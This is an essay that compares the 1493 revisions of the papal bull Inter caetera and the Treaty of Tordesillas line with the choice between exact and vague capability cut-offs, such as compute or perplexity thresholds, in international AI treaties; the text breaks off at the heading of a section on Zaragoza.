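# The 1493 revision of Inter caetera and the case for exact capability cut-offs in AI treaties

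## The question and the terms it needs

In May 1493, two months after Christopher Columbus returned from his first voyage, Pope Alexander VI granted the crown of Castile the lands its sailors had found or would find, so long as no Christian ruler already held them. He made the grant in a papal bull, a formal letter under the pope's seal, which is dated 3 May and sets no boundary. A revised bull, dated 4 May, repeats much of the text and adds a line from pole to pole. Both bulls are known by their opening words, *Inter caetera*. The English version of the revision places the line "one hundred leagues towards the west and south" of the Azores and Cape Verde islands (a league is a few miles). The revision was probably written months after the date it bears, according to Doctrine of Discovery, a website that carries an edition of the Latin text.

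Governments that want a treaty on artificial intelligence face a similar choice, because the treaty must state which AI systems it covers. They can write an exact cut-off, which is a number on a stated scale that decides whether the treaty covers a system, such as "any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations". Or they can write a vague definition, such as "the most advanced systems", and leave someone to judge borderline cases later. Should they use an exact cut-off? On the common account, the first bull failed because both crowns found it too vague. Do vague definitions in AI treaties fail in the same way? And do exact cut-offs invite gaming, where a developer changes the measured number to escape the rule without reducing the danger?

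The parallel is loose because gaming is likely to be a bigger worry for AI than it was for islands. A king who disliked the line of 1493 could dispute it, ignore it or bargain to move it, but he could not move an island to the other side, though he could have it drawn there on a map. A developer who dislikes a cut-off can often redesign the model so that it lands just below.

### Exact wording, measurement and tracking

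Arguments about "clear lines" tend to treat three properties as one. A rule's wording is exact if two people who agree on all the facts of a case must also agree on whether the rule covers it. The quantity in the rule is measurable if someone can establish those facts at a bearable cost and with an error too small to matter near the line. In a treaty, the other side, or a body that both sides trust, must be able to do this. The quantity tracks what the parties care about if the cases past the line are the ones that worry them, and remain so as the world changes.

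A fishing rule shows how these can differ. Suppose a lake's owners want anglers to leave young fish in the water until they have spawned once.

- "Put back any fish that has never spawned" is exact, and it tracks the owners' concern perfectly because it simply states that concern. But an angler on the bank usually cannot tell by looking.
- "Put back small fish" rests on something any angler can measure, and size goes with maturity well enough. Two anglers with the same fish and the same ruler can still disagree about "small".
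- "Put back any fish under 30 centimetres" cures both of those faults. It may track badly, though: where food is short, fish can mature at 25 centimetres, and where they grow fast, a fish of 35 centimetres may never have spawned.

The 30-centimetre rule is less exact than it looks until the owners decide whether to measure length to the fork of the tail or to its tip. If they choose the tip, an angler can squeeze the tail fin together to gain a little length and keep the fish. This is gaming, because the angler is responding to the rule. The number can also stop tracking maturity without gaming, as when the food supply changes and the fish begin to mature at another size.

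Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI capability with temperature. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, because each one measures something related to capability but not identical with it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up. A cut-off doesn't need equal steps, only a scale that puts systems in the right order near the line. Whether the usual measures do that depends on how developers build a model.

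### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers give it its abilities in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and other data from what came before, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to improve its predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, since a program that can predict a text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from this one process.

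Pretraining has a natural score. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its pretraining loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$, the same information on another scale. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4: it is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales.

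The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes that models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. He stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

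That gap is large in practice. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite of many capability tests. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, but a capability score of only 137. A limit on loss set between those two figures would have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. OpenAI measured its losses accurately, but they did not track capability. This problem goes beyond Lewis's uneven steps, because ranking the models by loss puts them in the wrong order.

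The problem has probably grown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's own composite index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincides with the labs' growing attention to reinforcement learning. This timing is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, but it fits the GPT-4o and o3 comparison.

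### Compute cut-offs and capability thresholds

Most exact cut-offs in AI law so far use a different measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers that a computer stores as a whole number and an exponent (12.345 as 12345 × 10^-3). FLOP/s means operations per second and describes how fast chips work. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. A limit on training compute is like a limit on distance, since slow chips that run for a year can reach the same total as fast chips that run for a month.

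The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes it easy to miss how far apart they are. 10^26, or 1e26, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. It is ten times 10^25 and a hundred times 10^24. A good data-centre chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours, 10^25 in under 12 days and 10^26 in a little under four months. Real training runs take longer because the chips operate well below their rated speed, but the ratios stay the same.

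A compute cut-off is an exact cut-off on this scale. A capability threshold is a limit on what the finished system can do, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help or scoring above some mark on a test. Limits on either compute or capability can be exact or vague. For example, "scores above 150 on a named index" is an exact capability threshold, while "very large training runs" is a vague description in terms of compute.

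Compute is useful as a threshold mostly because people can measure it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers can estimate it before they start training and others can verify it afterwards. It also singles out developers with a great deal of money, so a rule need not burden universities and small firms. Nobody can apply a capability threshold before training, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it. Even then, a poor result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring the ability out.

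Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cut-off misses more and more of the systems it was meant to cover. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a compute cut-off to serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the number.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms and accepts that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss fairly strong models. The main Californian and New York laws on frontier AI use that threshold, and Anthropic has been asking since June for one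 of 10^25. Models that fall below the threshold need not be the result of gaming, because training methods improved while the threshold stayed the same, as with the fish that begin to mature at another size.

The word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models to lie above 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If they do, the line still covers the top of the range and misses the tier just below it, which is a milder failure than the headline figure suggests.

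In the same discussion, backslashN relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. A treaty that used the same number but counted only pretraining would set a different rule, just as measuring a fish to the fork of its tail gives a different length from measuring it to the tip.

Perplexity has a worse version of this fault. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, so Anthropic's perplexity per token comes out lower for reasons unrelated to ability, and a naive comparison would put its models much nearer to any fixed limit. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the latter measured on OpenAI's own code. Both figures are exact, and each company can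 track its own progress with its own series. But a treaty inspector can learn almost nothing by comparing them unless the two companies first agree on a common text and a common way to count.

### Why the question is live

In November 2026, at a summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At an earlier summit, in September, they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the White House told reporters in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to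 set up AI safety channel*. Neither government has yet said publicly which systems the new term covers.

The labs have instead started with a way to measure AI systems and have not yet set a limit. On 22 November Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should sit or who would check compliance. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and a list of drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

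The evidence on this choice comes from the papal and treaty documents, legal and economic theory, the record of arms-control treaties with numerical limits, statistical studies of how firms behave just below a cut-off, the first AI laws, tests of the yardsticks themselves, and the views of treaty drafters and surveyed experts. The bulls of 1493 are a single case, with two crowns, an unusual arbiter and no comparison group. They can therefore suggest how a vague grant or an exact line might go wrong, but they cannot prove that either one generally does.

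## The documents of 1493: what the first bull said and why it was revised

Castile and Portugal had divided part of the Atlantic well before Columbus sailed. The Treaty of Alcáçovas, which ended their war in 1479, left the Canary Islands to Castile. Portugal got the Azores, Madeira, the Cape Verde Islands and a free hand along the African coast. Pope Sixtus IV confirmed these terms in 1481 in the bull *Aeterni regis*. He also approved whatever Portugal might later discover "in the Ocean Seas", as the historian William Henry Scott explains in a passage quoted in *The Papal Bull Inter Caetera of May 4, 1493* (Modrow and Smith, 2022). Europeans did not know that the Americas existed, and their geographers thought that a single ocean stretched from western Europe to eastern Asia. Scott concludes that King Ferdinand, who ruled Castile jointly with Queen Isabella, broke his oath when he sent Columbus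 into that ocean.

On its widest reading, the grant of 1481 already gave Portugal anything Columbus might find. Columbus came home by way of Lisbon in March 1493 and reported to King John II of Portugal before he reached Spain. According to NativeWeb, a site that carries Frances Davenport's 1917 translation of the revised bull, John held that the islands fell within the limits of earlier papal grants. He took the treaty to reserve everything south of the Canaries for Portugal, and all the islands Columbus had reported lie south of them. Castile could answer that the treaty was about the seas off West Africa. Columbus wrote that he had orders to stay away from Guinea and the Portuguese gold post there, as Harrisse (1897) notes in *The Diplomatic History of America*. Both readings were defensible, and John began to fit out a fleet.

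Ferdinand and Isabella turned to Rome. Popes had long claimed a special authority over islands, and the encyclopedia article *Alexandrine Bulls* lists England, Sicily and, from the fourteenth century, the Canaries among the places they claimed the right to grant. Alexander VI was also unusually willing to help. He came from Valencia, in Ferdinand's lands, and Ferdinand had given his family bishoprics and a duchy. That spring Alexander had joined an Italian alliance friendly to France, Spain's rival, but he was anxious to keep Ferdinand's goodwill.

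### What each bull granted

Both bulls open with a long preamble about spreading the Christian faith. They differ in the clauses that a lawyer would turn to first.

| | First bull (dated 3 May) | Revised bull (dated 4 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the land | Ferdinand and Isabella, and their heirs as rulers of Castile and León | The same |
| Which land | Lands found or still to be found in the west, towards the Indies | Lands found or still to be found west and south of a line, towards India or anywhere else |
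| Exception | Land under the actual rule of a Christian | Land that a Christian ruler actually held up to Christmas 1492 |
| Safeguard for other rulers | Any right that a Christian prince has been given | The rights of a Christian prince who actually held the land by that Christmas |
| Privileges in the new lands | The same as Portugal's in Africa | No mention |
| Voyages without Castile's permission | A ban on visits to the lands granted | A ban that covers the lands beyond the line and binds people of every rank, kings included |

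Alexander addressed both documents to Castile alone. He mentioned Portugal in the first bull only to define Castile's privileges as those that Portuguese kings already enjoyed in Africa. Harrisse insists that this passage did nothing to protect Portugal, and he is right about the wording. Alexander left Portugal out of the revised bull and moved the passage on privileges into a separate one, *Eximiae devotionis*, which bears the same date as the first bull, 3 May. Harrisse thought this shorter bull was meant for everyday use, with captains carrying certified copies to show anyone who challenged them.

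*Inter caetera* contains no grant to Portugal. East of the line, John had whatever he could claim under older documents, as before. Some modern summaries make the revision look more even-handed than it was. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's introduction to its English text of the bull, for example, the pope gave everything west of the line to Spain and everything east of it to Portugal.

The change to the safeguard mattered more to John. In the first bull Alexander declared that he was withdrawing "no right conferred on any Christian prince". John's claim to the new islands was such a right, because he had no settlers or fort there and relied on the grants of earlier popes. In the revised bull Alexander instead protected princes who were in actual possession, which did not help John.

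The date in the exception is also an exact cut-off. Under the first bull, a Portuguese captain might have reached an undiscovered island, raised a flag and argued that Castile could not have the land because it was now under a Christian ruler. Modrow and Smith write that Ferdinand and Isabella feared such a race, for which Portugal was much better placed. With the exception fixed at Christmas 1492, winning the race no longer helped. Nobody has shown that the drafters chose the date for this reason, and Christmas was also the day on which the bull's calendar began the year 1493. Still, the date stopped a rival from changing the facts to qualify for the exception, and an AI treaty would have to do something similar to prevent gaming.

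Neither crown consulted the people who lived on the islands. *Spanish De Jure Myths (1493–1573)*, a chapter on Spanish colonial law, points to wording in the first bull that suggests Castile's messengers had to take possession of a land as well as find it. Columbus thought he had done this. In *Carta a Luis de Santángel*, a letter dated 15 February 1493, he reports that he took possession of all the islands by proclamation, with the royal banner unfurled, and that nobody contradicted him. His one interpreter spoke Hebrew, Aramaic and some Arabic, none of which the islanders spoke. Alexander VI knew from Columbus's reports that many people lived there peacefully. But the bull's exception for existing rulers covered only Christian ones, and its preamble includes among his aims that "barbarous nations be overthrown and brought to the faith itself". Later in 1493, several leaders on Hispaniola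 destroyed the fort that Columbus had left there.

### Where the new line ran

It is hard to tell from the text of the revised bull where the line goes, even though the bull is reputed to have replaced a vague grant with an exact one.

The first problem is the word "south". Alexander placed the line "to the west and south" of the islands and granted the lands west and south of it. But the line is a meridian, running from pole to pole, so land can lie east or west of it but not south of it.

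The word "south" is probably a drafting accident. In *Eximiae devotionis* the lands lie towards "the Western regions" and in "the Ocean-sea", and the same pair of phrases appears in other documents from these months. Columbus planned to sail further south on his next voyage. If a drafter replaced "Ocean Sea" with "south" wherever the pair occurred, to cover that plan, "south" would also have ended up in the description of the line, where it makes no sense. On this reading, "south" can be ignored and the line is a meridian one hundred leagues west of the islands.

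To give every word a meaning, a reader could suppose that there are two borders, one running north to south and another running east to west, a hundred leagues south of the islands. If a league was about six kilometres, a common value at the time, a hundred leagues is a little over five degrees of latitude. Measured from the Cape Verde Islands, that puts the southern border at about 10 or 11 degrees north. Hispaniola lies farther north, between 17 and 20 degrees. If land had to be both west and south of the borders, Castile would have lost the islands it had gone to Rome to secure. If either was enough, Castile would have gained much of the African coast that Portuguese ships had been exploring for decades, except any places that Portugal already held.

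The line could also slant. The Azores lie further west than the Cape Verde Islands, so a line that stayed a fixed distance from both groups would run from north-north-west to south-south-east, with land to its south-west. This reading gives "south" a meaning, but nobody in 1493 is known to have drawn such a line.

The second problem is that the starting point is ambiguous. The line is to be a hundred leagues from "any of the islands" (*qualibet insularum* in the Latin that Modrow and Smith print). In both languages, the phrase can mean every island or whichever one you choose. No meridian can be exactly a hundred leagues from every island, because the islands span more than eight degrees of longitude. If the line must be at least that far from each island, it is measured from the westernmost of the Azores and falls near 38 degrees west. If a single island is enough, Castile could measure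 from the easternmost of the Cape Verde Islands and put the line near 28 degrees west.

These two lines are about 1,000 kilometres apart in the tropics, so the choice of island matters more than the hundred leagues. The eastern tip of Brazil, at about 35 degrees west, lies between them, so Castile receives all of Brazil on one reading and all but a piece of it on the other. Harrisse points out a third possibility, that "Cabo Verde" might mean the cape on the African mainland. A line a hundred leagues west of the cape would pass through Portugal's own Cape Verde Islands, which is reason enough to doubt that anyone meant it.

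So the wording of the revised bull is not exact, and even perfect maps and an agreed length for the league would not have fixed that. Harrisse observes that Alexander also set no limit to the west, and since educated people knew the earth was round, Castile could argue that its share continued around the globe into regions Portugal considered its own.

The unclear starting point did little harm in 1493, though. The islands Columbus had found lie at least about 30 degrees west of the westernmost version of the line, so they fall on Castile's side under any reading that treats the line as a meridian. A badly drawn line can still settle cases far from it, but it causes trouble when a case lies close, as Brazil did when Portuguese sailors reached it in 1500.

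### Who asked for the revision

Encyclopedia articles that repeat the common account of the first bull's failure tend to cite no source. The account can be true only if Portugal and Castile both objected to the first bull before the pope revised it, and did so because they could not tell what it covered.

The first bull and the revised bull are dated one day apart, but the dates are wrong. The clerks who handled the bulls in Rome noted the month in which they began to process each one. They recorded April for the first bull, June for the revised bull and July for *Eximiae devotionis*. In 1916 the historian Herman Vander Linden concluded that the later two had been backdated. Harrisse had used the one-day gap to argue that there was no time for objections between the first bull and its revision, because the papal court worked too slowly for a dispute to start and finish within twenty-four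 hours.

*Spanish De Jure Myths* accepts that the order of the bulls remains disputed, but argues that *Eximiae devotionis* came before the revised bull because the territory described grows from one document to the next and *Eximiae devotionis* resembles the first bull in its wording. This is weaker evidence than the clerks' notes, since a drafter can copy old wording at any time. The order does not affect the present question, because on either view several weeks passed between the first bull and the line, which was enough time for someone to complain.

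The pope's secretary sent the first bull to Spain on 17 May. On 28 May Ferdinand and Isabella confirmed Columbus's titles in a document that describes the ocean as theirs west of a line "from one pole to the other", passing through the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. The revised bull followed in June, with a similar line a hundred leagues further west. A certified copy existed in Barcelona by 19 July, and on 4 August the monarchs sent one to Columbus to show wherever he went. The line appears in a Castilian document before it appears in a papal one, which is good evidence that the idea came from Castile. Historians could see this sequence only after they had corrected the dates.

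Castile also had clear reasons to want a new text. By the end of May its envoys were negotiating with Portugal, and the monarchs had learned that John meant to keep discoveries in the south for himself, but the first bull covered only the west. Modrow and Smith think it can hardly have satisfied Ferdinand and Isabella, because it preserved every existing right of other Christian princes. Nearly all the changes in the revised bull address these concerns. It extended the grant to the south and towards India, reduced the safeguard, and added a date to the exception. NativeWeb describes the bulls of May as "highly favorable to Castile", and a comparison of the clauses supports this.

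On 28 May the monarchs had claimed the sea from the islands westwards, but the bull they received a few weeks later started the grant a hundred leagues beyond the islands. Portugal may have influenced Castile's decision to give up this strip of ocean. *Spanish De Jure Myths* treats the origin of the figure as unknown but mentions the possibility that it came out of further talks between the crowns, since Portugal was worried about a broad reading of the first bull. Other historians have repeated the suggestion that Portugal's ambassador prompted the change.

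Portugal did have reason to worry. Harrisse notes that the first bull set no eastern limit to the ocean it granted Castile, so on a strict reading the grant might have begun at the coast of Europe. Any line was an improvement for Portugal. If Portugal objected because the grant was too open-ended, half of the common story is correct.

The documents give this version little support. Harrisse looked for traces of a Portuguese protest and had archivists search the Vatican and Lateran collections in 1867 and 1880, but they found none. He also followed the story back through the chroniclers and found that they had mostly copied one another. The earliest of them, Ruy de Pina, describes quarrels and embassies between the two kingdoms but no dispute in Rome. Portugal may not even have had ambassadors there when the first bull came out. A spoken protest would leave no record, so the failed search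 does not prove that nobody protested. But Portugal lost its safeguard in the revision, so any protest would have failed badly. John is also unlikely to have asked for a hundred leagues, because he regarded himself as the lawful ruler of a third of the world, including the places Columbus had just visited.

Some explanations of the strip don't involve a protest. Harrisse guessed that the pope's geographers chose a hundred leagues as a safe margin around lands that earlier popes had given to Portugal. Alexander von Humboldt, the nineteenth-century naturalist, thought the figure came from Columbus, who had noticed changes in the compass, the sea and the air at about that distance from the Azores. Harrisse replied that Columbus had recorded these observations only in his journal, which nobody in Rome had seen. That was a fair reply while people believed that Rome drew the line in early May.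 It is much weaker if the line came from Barcelona, because Columbus was there in May and could have explained his reasons in person.

The best evidence for Columbus's role is a letter that the monarchs sent him on 5 September. In it they pass on a rumour of rich lands between southern Africa and "the line that you said *debía venir* in the pope's bull". The Spanish words can mean either that the line was due to appear in the bull or that it ought to appear there, and historians have read them both ways. On either reading, the monarchs remembered Columbus as the person who had spoken in favour of the line. They also offer to have the bull amended if he thinks it necessary, so they evidently thought they could get a papal bull changed on his advice. Later that month they obtained another bull, *Dudum siquidem*, which extended the grant towards the east.

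All this best fits Vander Linden's reading that Castile asked for the revision on Columbus's advice, wanting more land and a firmer title to it. The first bull's vagueness may also have been a reason, since Castile wanted to keep foreign ships out and "west of this line" is easier to enforce against them than "in the west". But for Castile, the first bull's main faults were that it covered too little and left too many rights to Portugal. Exact wording would not have fixed either fault, because a perfectly clear line could still have given Castile less.

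The Portuguese complaint that appears in the sources is about the line's location. According to an introduction to *Inter caetera* hosted by Miami University in Ohio, Portugal was unhappy with it and negotiated a treaty a year later to move the line further west. John dealt directly with Castile rather than competing for favours in Rome, and in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494 the two crowns agreed that no act of the pope could release either of them from its terms. Castile took the bulls seriously enough to go back to Rome repeatedly for better versions and to send Columbus to sea with a copy. John had more reason to disregard them, as nobody had consulted him about the contents.

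The documents show that one crown obtained a line, in a place that suited it, from an authority it could influence, and that the other crown then bargained over its position. If both crowns had found the first bull unworkable and agreed on a line to replace it, 1493 would be a case of rivals discovering that they needed an exact cut-off. A government that proposes an exact cut-off for AI may also be seeking one that suits it, and its rivals would be sensible to ask which systems fall on each side.

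The bulls are weak evidence of motive. In the revised text, as Modrow and Smith translate it, Alexander uses a standard formula to declare that he is acting "by our own impulse, not at your or someone else's request". But when Ferdinand and Isabella sent Columbus his copy on 4 August, they told him that they had applied to Rome for the bull. Their letter of instructions to the ambassadors in Rome, from late May or June, might settle the question, but historians have had to infer its contents from the bull that came back.

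## How the measured line worked in practice, 1493 to 1777

Alexander VI undercut the revised bull's line about three months after setting it, when he issued *Dudum siquidem* in September 1493. The new bull extended Castile's grant to any land its ships might find while sailing west or south, even if that land lay in the east or belonged to India. After that the line hardly limited Castile, because a captain could cross it, keep going and claim whatever he reached in Asia. Alexander also denied John II's claims to any lands Portugal did not already hold, according to EBSCO's *Treaty of Tordesillas*.

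This probably worried John more than losing Columbus's islands. Portuguese ships had rounded the southern tip of Africa in 1488, and India was the next goal. Yet Alexander had not moved the line. An AI treaty could lose its force in the same way if its drafters set an exact limit on training compute and then exempted, say, any model built for national defence.

### The bargain of 1494

John gave up on Rome and negotiated directly with Ferdinand and Isabella. The two sides signed a treaty at Tordesillas on 7 June 1494, which is printed in *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803*, a collection of translated documents (Blair and Robertson, 2004; first published 1903). In his introduction, the historian Edward Bourne finds John's claim under the treaty of 1479 weak, but thinks John had a fair complaint that a line only a hundred leagues out gave Portuguese ships too little room on their African voyages.

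The complaint was also easy to satisfy. Columbus had put his islands more than 900 leagues west of the Canaries, so Ferdinand and Isabella could give up a few hundred leagues of ocean without losing any land they knew of. The negotiators moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, a point they took to be about halfway to the new islands.

The Treaty of Tordesillas is better drafted than the revised bull. The negotiators measured from one group of islands instead of two, dropped the puzzling word "south" and gave Portugal a zone of its own. If one crown's ships found land in the other's zone, that crown had to hand it over. Columbus was away on his second voyage, so they also provided for discoveries that Europe had not yet heard about. Any land his ships had found by 20 June would go to Portugal if it lay within the first 250 leagues, and to Castile if it lay within the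 remaining 120.

The negotiators also saw that somebody would have to go and find the line. Within ten months each crown was to send one or two small ships to Gran Canaria, with equal numbers of pilots and astronomers, and some of each side's experts would travel on the other's ships. The party would sail to the Cape Verde Islands, then due west for 370 leagues, and sign a record of the spot that would bind both kingdoms for ever. If the line crossed land, they would put up a tower or other mark.

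In April 1495 the two crowns postponed the joint voyage to measure the line. They agreed that their experts should first meet on the frontier and settle on a method, to avoid quarrelling about it at sea. The crowns also thought the voyage useless until someone had found land for the line to divide. After such a find, either crown could demand the measurement, which would have to follow within ten months. In the meantime, mapmakers had to draw the line on every new chart. The delay was sensible, since measuring a line through empty water costs money and settles nothing. But the voyage never took place, even after Portuguese sailors reached Brazil in 1500.

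### How far is 370 leagues?

The Cape Verde Islands span about two and a half degrees of longitude, and the negotiators did not say which island to measure from. They also did not define the league, which varied from country to country, as the encyclopedia article *Tordesillas, Treaty of* points out. They left the method to the voyagers, who could work out the distance "by degrees, or by any other manner".

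A rough calculation gives an idea of how much these gaps matter. Navigators converted leagues into degrees at a fixed rate, and two common rates were 16⅔ and 17½ leagues to a degree on the equator. Degrees of longitude get shorter towards the poles, so 370 leagues cover slightly more of them at the Cape Verde Islands than they would on the equator. If $n$ leagues make a degree on the equator, then 370 leagues due west along latitude $\varphi$ cover

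$$\frac{370}{n\cos\varphi}$$

degrees of longitude. At 17½ leagues to a degree that is 21.1 degrees on the equator, 22.0 at Boa Vista, the easternmost island (16.1° N, 22.8° W), and 22.1 at Santo Antão, the westernmost (17.1° N, 25.2° W). The other rate adds about another degree. The line then falls at these longitudes:

| Measured from | 17½ leagues to a degree | 16⅔ leagues to a degree |
|---|---|---|
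| Boa Vista | 44.8° W | 45.9° W |
| Santo Antão | 47.3° W | 48.4° W |

The easternmost and westernmost versions of the line are 3.6 degrees apart, or about 400 kilometres where the line meets the north coast of Brazil. The choice of island accounts for roughly two-thirds of that difference. Whichever rate the navigator uses, São Paulo, at 46.6° W, is in Castile's zone if the measurement starts from Boa Vista and in Portugal's if it starts from Santo Antão.

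Some authorities used rates much further apart than these. In 1524 Hernando Colón, Columbus's son, listed the values he had found in the works of scholars. His father had counted 14⅙ leagues to a degree, while the figure he gives for the ancient Greek geographer Eratosthenes works out at 21⅞. Before any correction for latitude, 370 leagues come to 26 degrees at Columbus's rate and 17 at Eratosthenes's.

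The lines mapmakers drew varied more than those in the table. Harrisse converted several to modern longitudes. He put the line on the Cantino map, a Portuguese world map from about 1502, at 42.5° W. The line on Diogo Ribeiro's 1529 map, which historians treat as a guide to Spain's lost official chart, is near 49.8° W, about 800 kilometres further west. That gap is twice what the choice of island and league can explain. Mistakes about the size of the earth and the shape of the coast presumably account for much of the rest.

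Jaime Ferrer, whom Ferdinand and Isabella consulted in 1495, put the line 18 degrees west of the middle of the islands, on a globe about a fifth too large. If his league was about 6.15 kilometres, as Harrisse inferred, his line was at about 45.6° W. The figure of 47°37′ W sometimes given for Ferrer does not fit that distance. Modern reference works still give different positions for the line. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* puts it at 46°37′ W, Levesque's *The History of Micronesia* at about 47° W, and the encyclopedia article *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)* between 48° and 49° W.

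Even with agreement on the island and the league, navigators could not tell when they had reached the line. They could find their latitude from the height of the sun or the pole star, but to find longitude they needed to compare local time with the time at a known place. The earth turns one degree in four minutes, so a clock twenty minutes off gives a longitude five degrees off, and no clock of the period kept time at sea even that well. Pilots instead estimated their speed and course. Colón lists currents, head winds, the weight of the cargo, a dirty hull and wet sails among the things that spoil such estimates.

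### The Moluccas dispute

For a generation none of this did much harm. Then Spain and Portugal came into dispute over the Moluccas, small islands on the far side of the world, in what is now Indonesia, that were the only known source of cloves. Portuguese ships reached them in 1512. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese captain, then persuaded Charles I of Spain, grandson of Ferdinand and Isabella, that the islands lay in Spain's half of the world. Magellan died on the way, but two of his ships reached the islands from the east in 1521.

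The idea that half the world belonged to Spain was new. Bourne finds no reference in the bulls or the treaty to a line that continues round the globe, and thinks the original understanding was that Portugal would explore eastwards and Castile westwards, and whichever arrived first would keep what it found. Portugal also had its own papal bull, in which Leo X had confirmed in 1514 its right to whatever it won from non-Christians as far as the Indies and anywhere else, "even although at present unknown to us".

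The first dispute was over the word "found", which the negotiators of the 1494 treaty had left undefined despite their care over the number of leagues. The treaty required a king whose ships found land in the other's zone to surrender it. In 1523 Portugal's ambassadors claimed that Portugal had found the Moluccas, so Charles would have to ask for them and prove his case. Charles replied that finding land means taking possession of it, and that since his captains had done so and the Portuguese had not, Portugal would have to ask him.

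In 1524 the two crowns referred the question to a joint commission, which met on the frontier between Badajoz and Elvas from 11 April to 31 May. Each side appointed three lawyers to decide who possessed the islands, and three astronomers and three pilots to decide whose side of the line they lay on. All of them swore to set aside love, hate and interest. The lawyers spent the seven weeks arguing over which country was the plaintiff and never heard evidence.

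The astronomers and pilots made slightly more progress. On 13 May they voted on the island from which to measure. Spain's judges chose Santo Antão, the westernmost, and Portugal's chose Sal or Boa Vista in the east. Each side's choice would have given the other more of Brazil. But if the line continues around the globe, moving it west in the Atlantic also moves it west in Asia, where Portugal would lose territory. Both crowns cared more about Asia's cloves than about Brazil. The Spanish judges argued that in 1494 the king of Portugal had wanted the line as far west as possible. This was true, but a line further west no longer helped Portugal.

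On 28 May both sides brought globes. The Portuguese globe showed 137 degrees of longitude from Sal and Boa Vista eastwards to the Moluccas, and the Spanish one showed 183. The true figure is about 150. The Moluccas lie at about 127° E, which is between 172 and 176 degrees east of the line in all four versions in the table. If the line did go round the world, Portugal's half extended to 180 degrees, so the islands were Portugal's, as Levesque also concludes. The argument over Santo Antão and Boa Vista could not have changed the result.

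Each side's experts unanimously backed their own king. Three of Spain's advisers, Tomás Durán, Sebastian Cabot and Juan Vespucci, wrote that it would serve Charles best to count as few leagues as possible to a degree, because a voyage of known length would then cover more degrees and put the Moluccas in his zone. They settled for 17½, the usual rate among sailors in both countries. The Spanish judges accused Portugal of ordering the route to India shortened on all its maps and of burning older maps that showed it longer. If this is true, Portugal was plainly gaming the measurement. Portugal's low figure is consistent with the charge, though honest errors of that size were common. The surviving record is also slanted, since its Castilian compiler dismisses Portugal's arguments for Boa Vista as "trifling reasons which are not worth recording".

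On 30 May the Portuguese proposed to find the longitudes by observing the moon and its eclipses, and asked for another month. The Spanish called this a way of wasting time. Both sides may have been right, since astronomers did eventually solve the problem partly with the moon, but not in a month, and the delay suited Portugal. Colón had already written in April that neither side could convince the other, and that no judgment was possible until both had agreed on the length of a degree and sent ships to measure the longitude. In effect, he wanted the joint voyage of 1494. Without a shared instrument, each side measured on its own scale, much as AI labs do now with pretraining loss.

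### The purchase at Zaragoza

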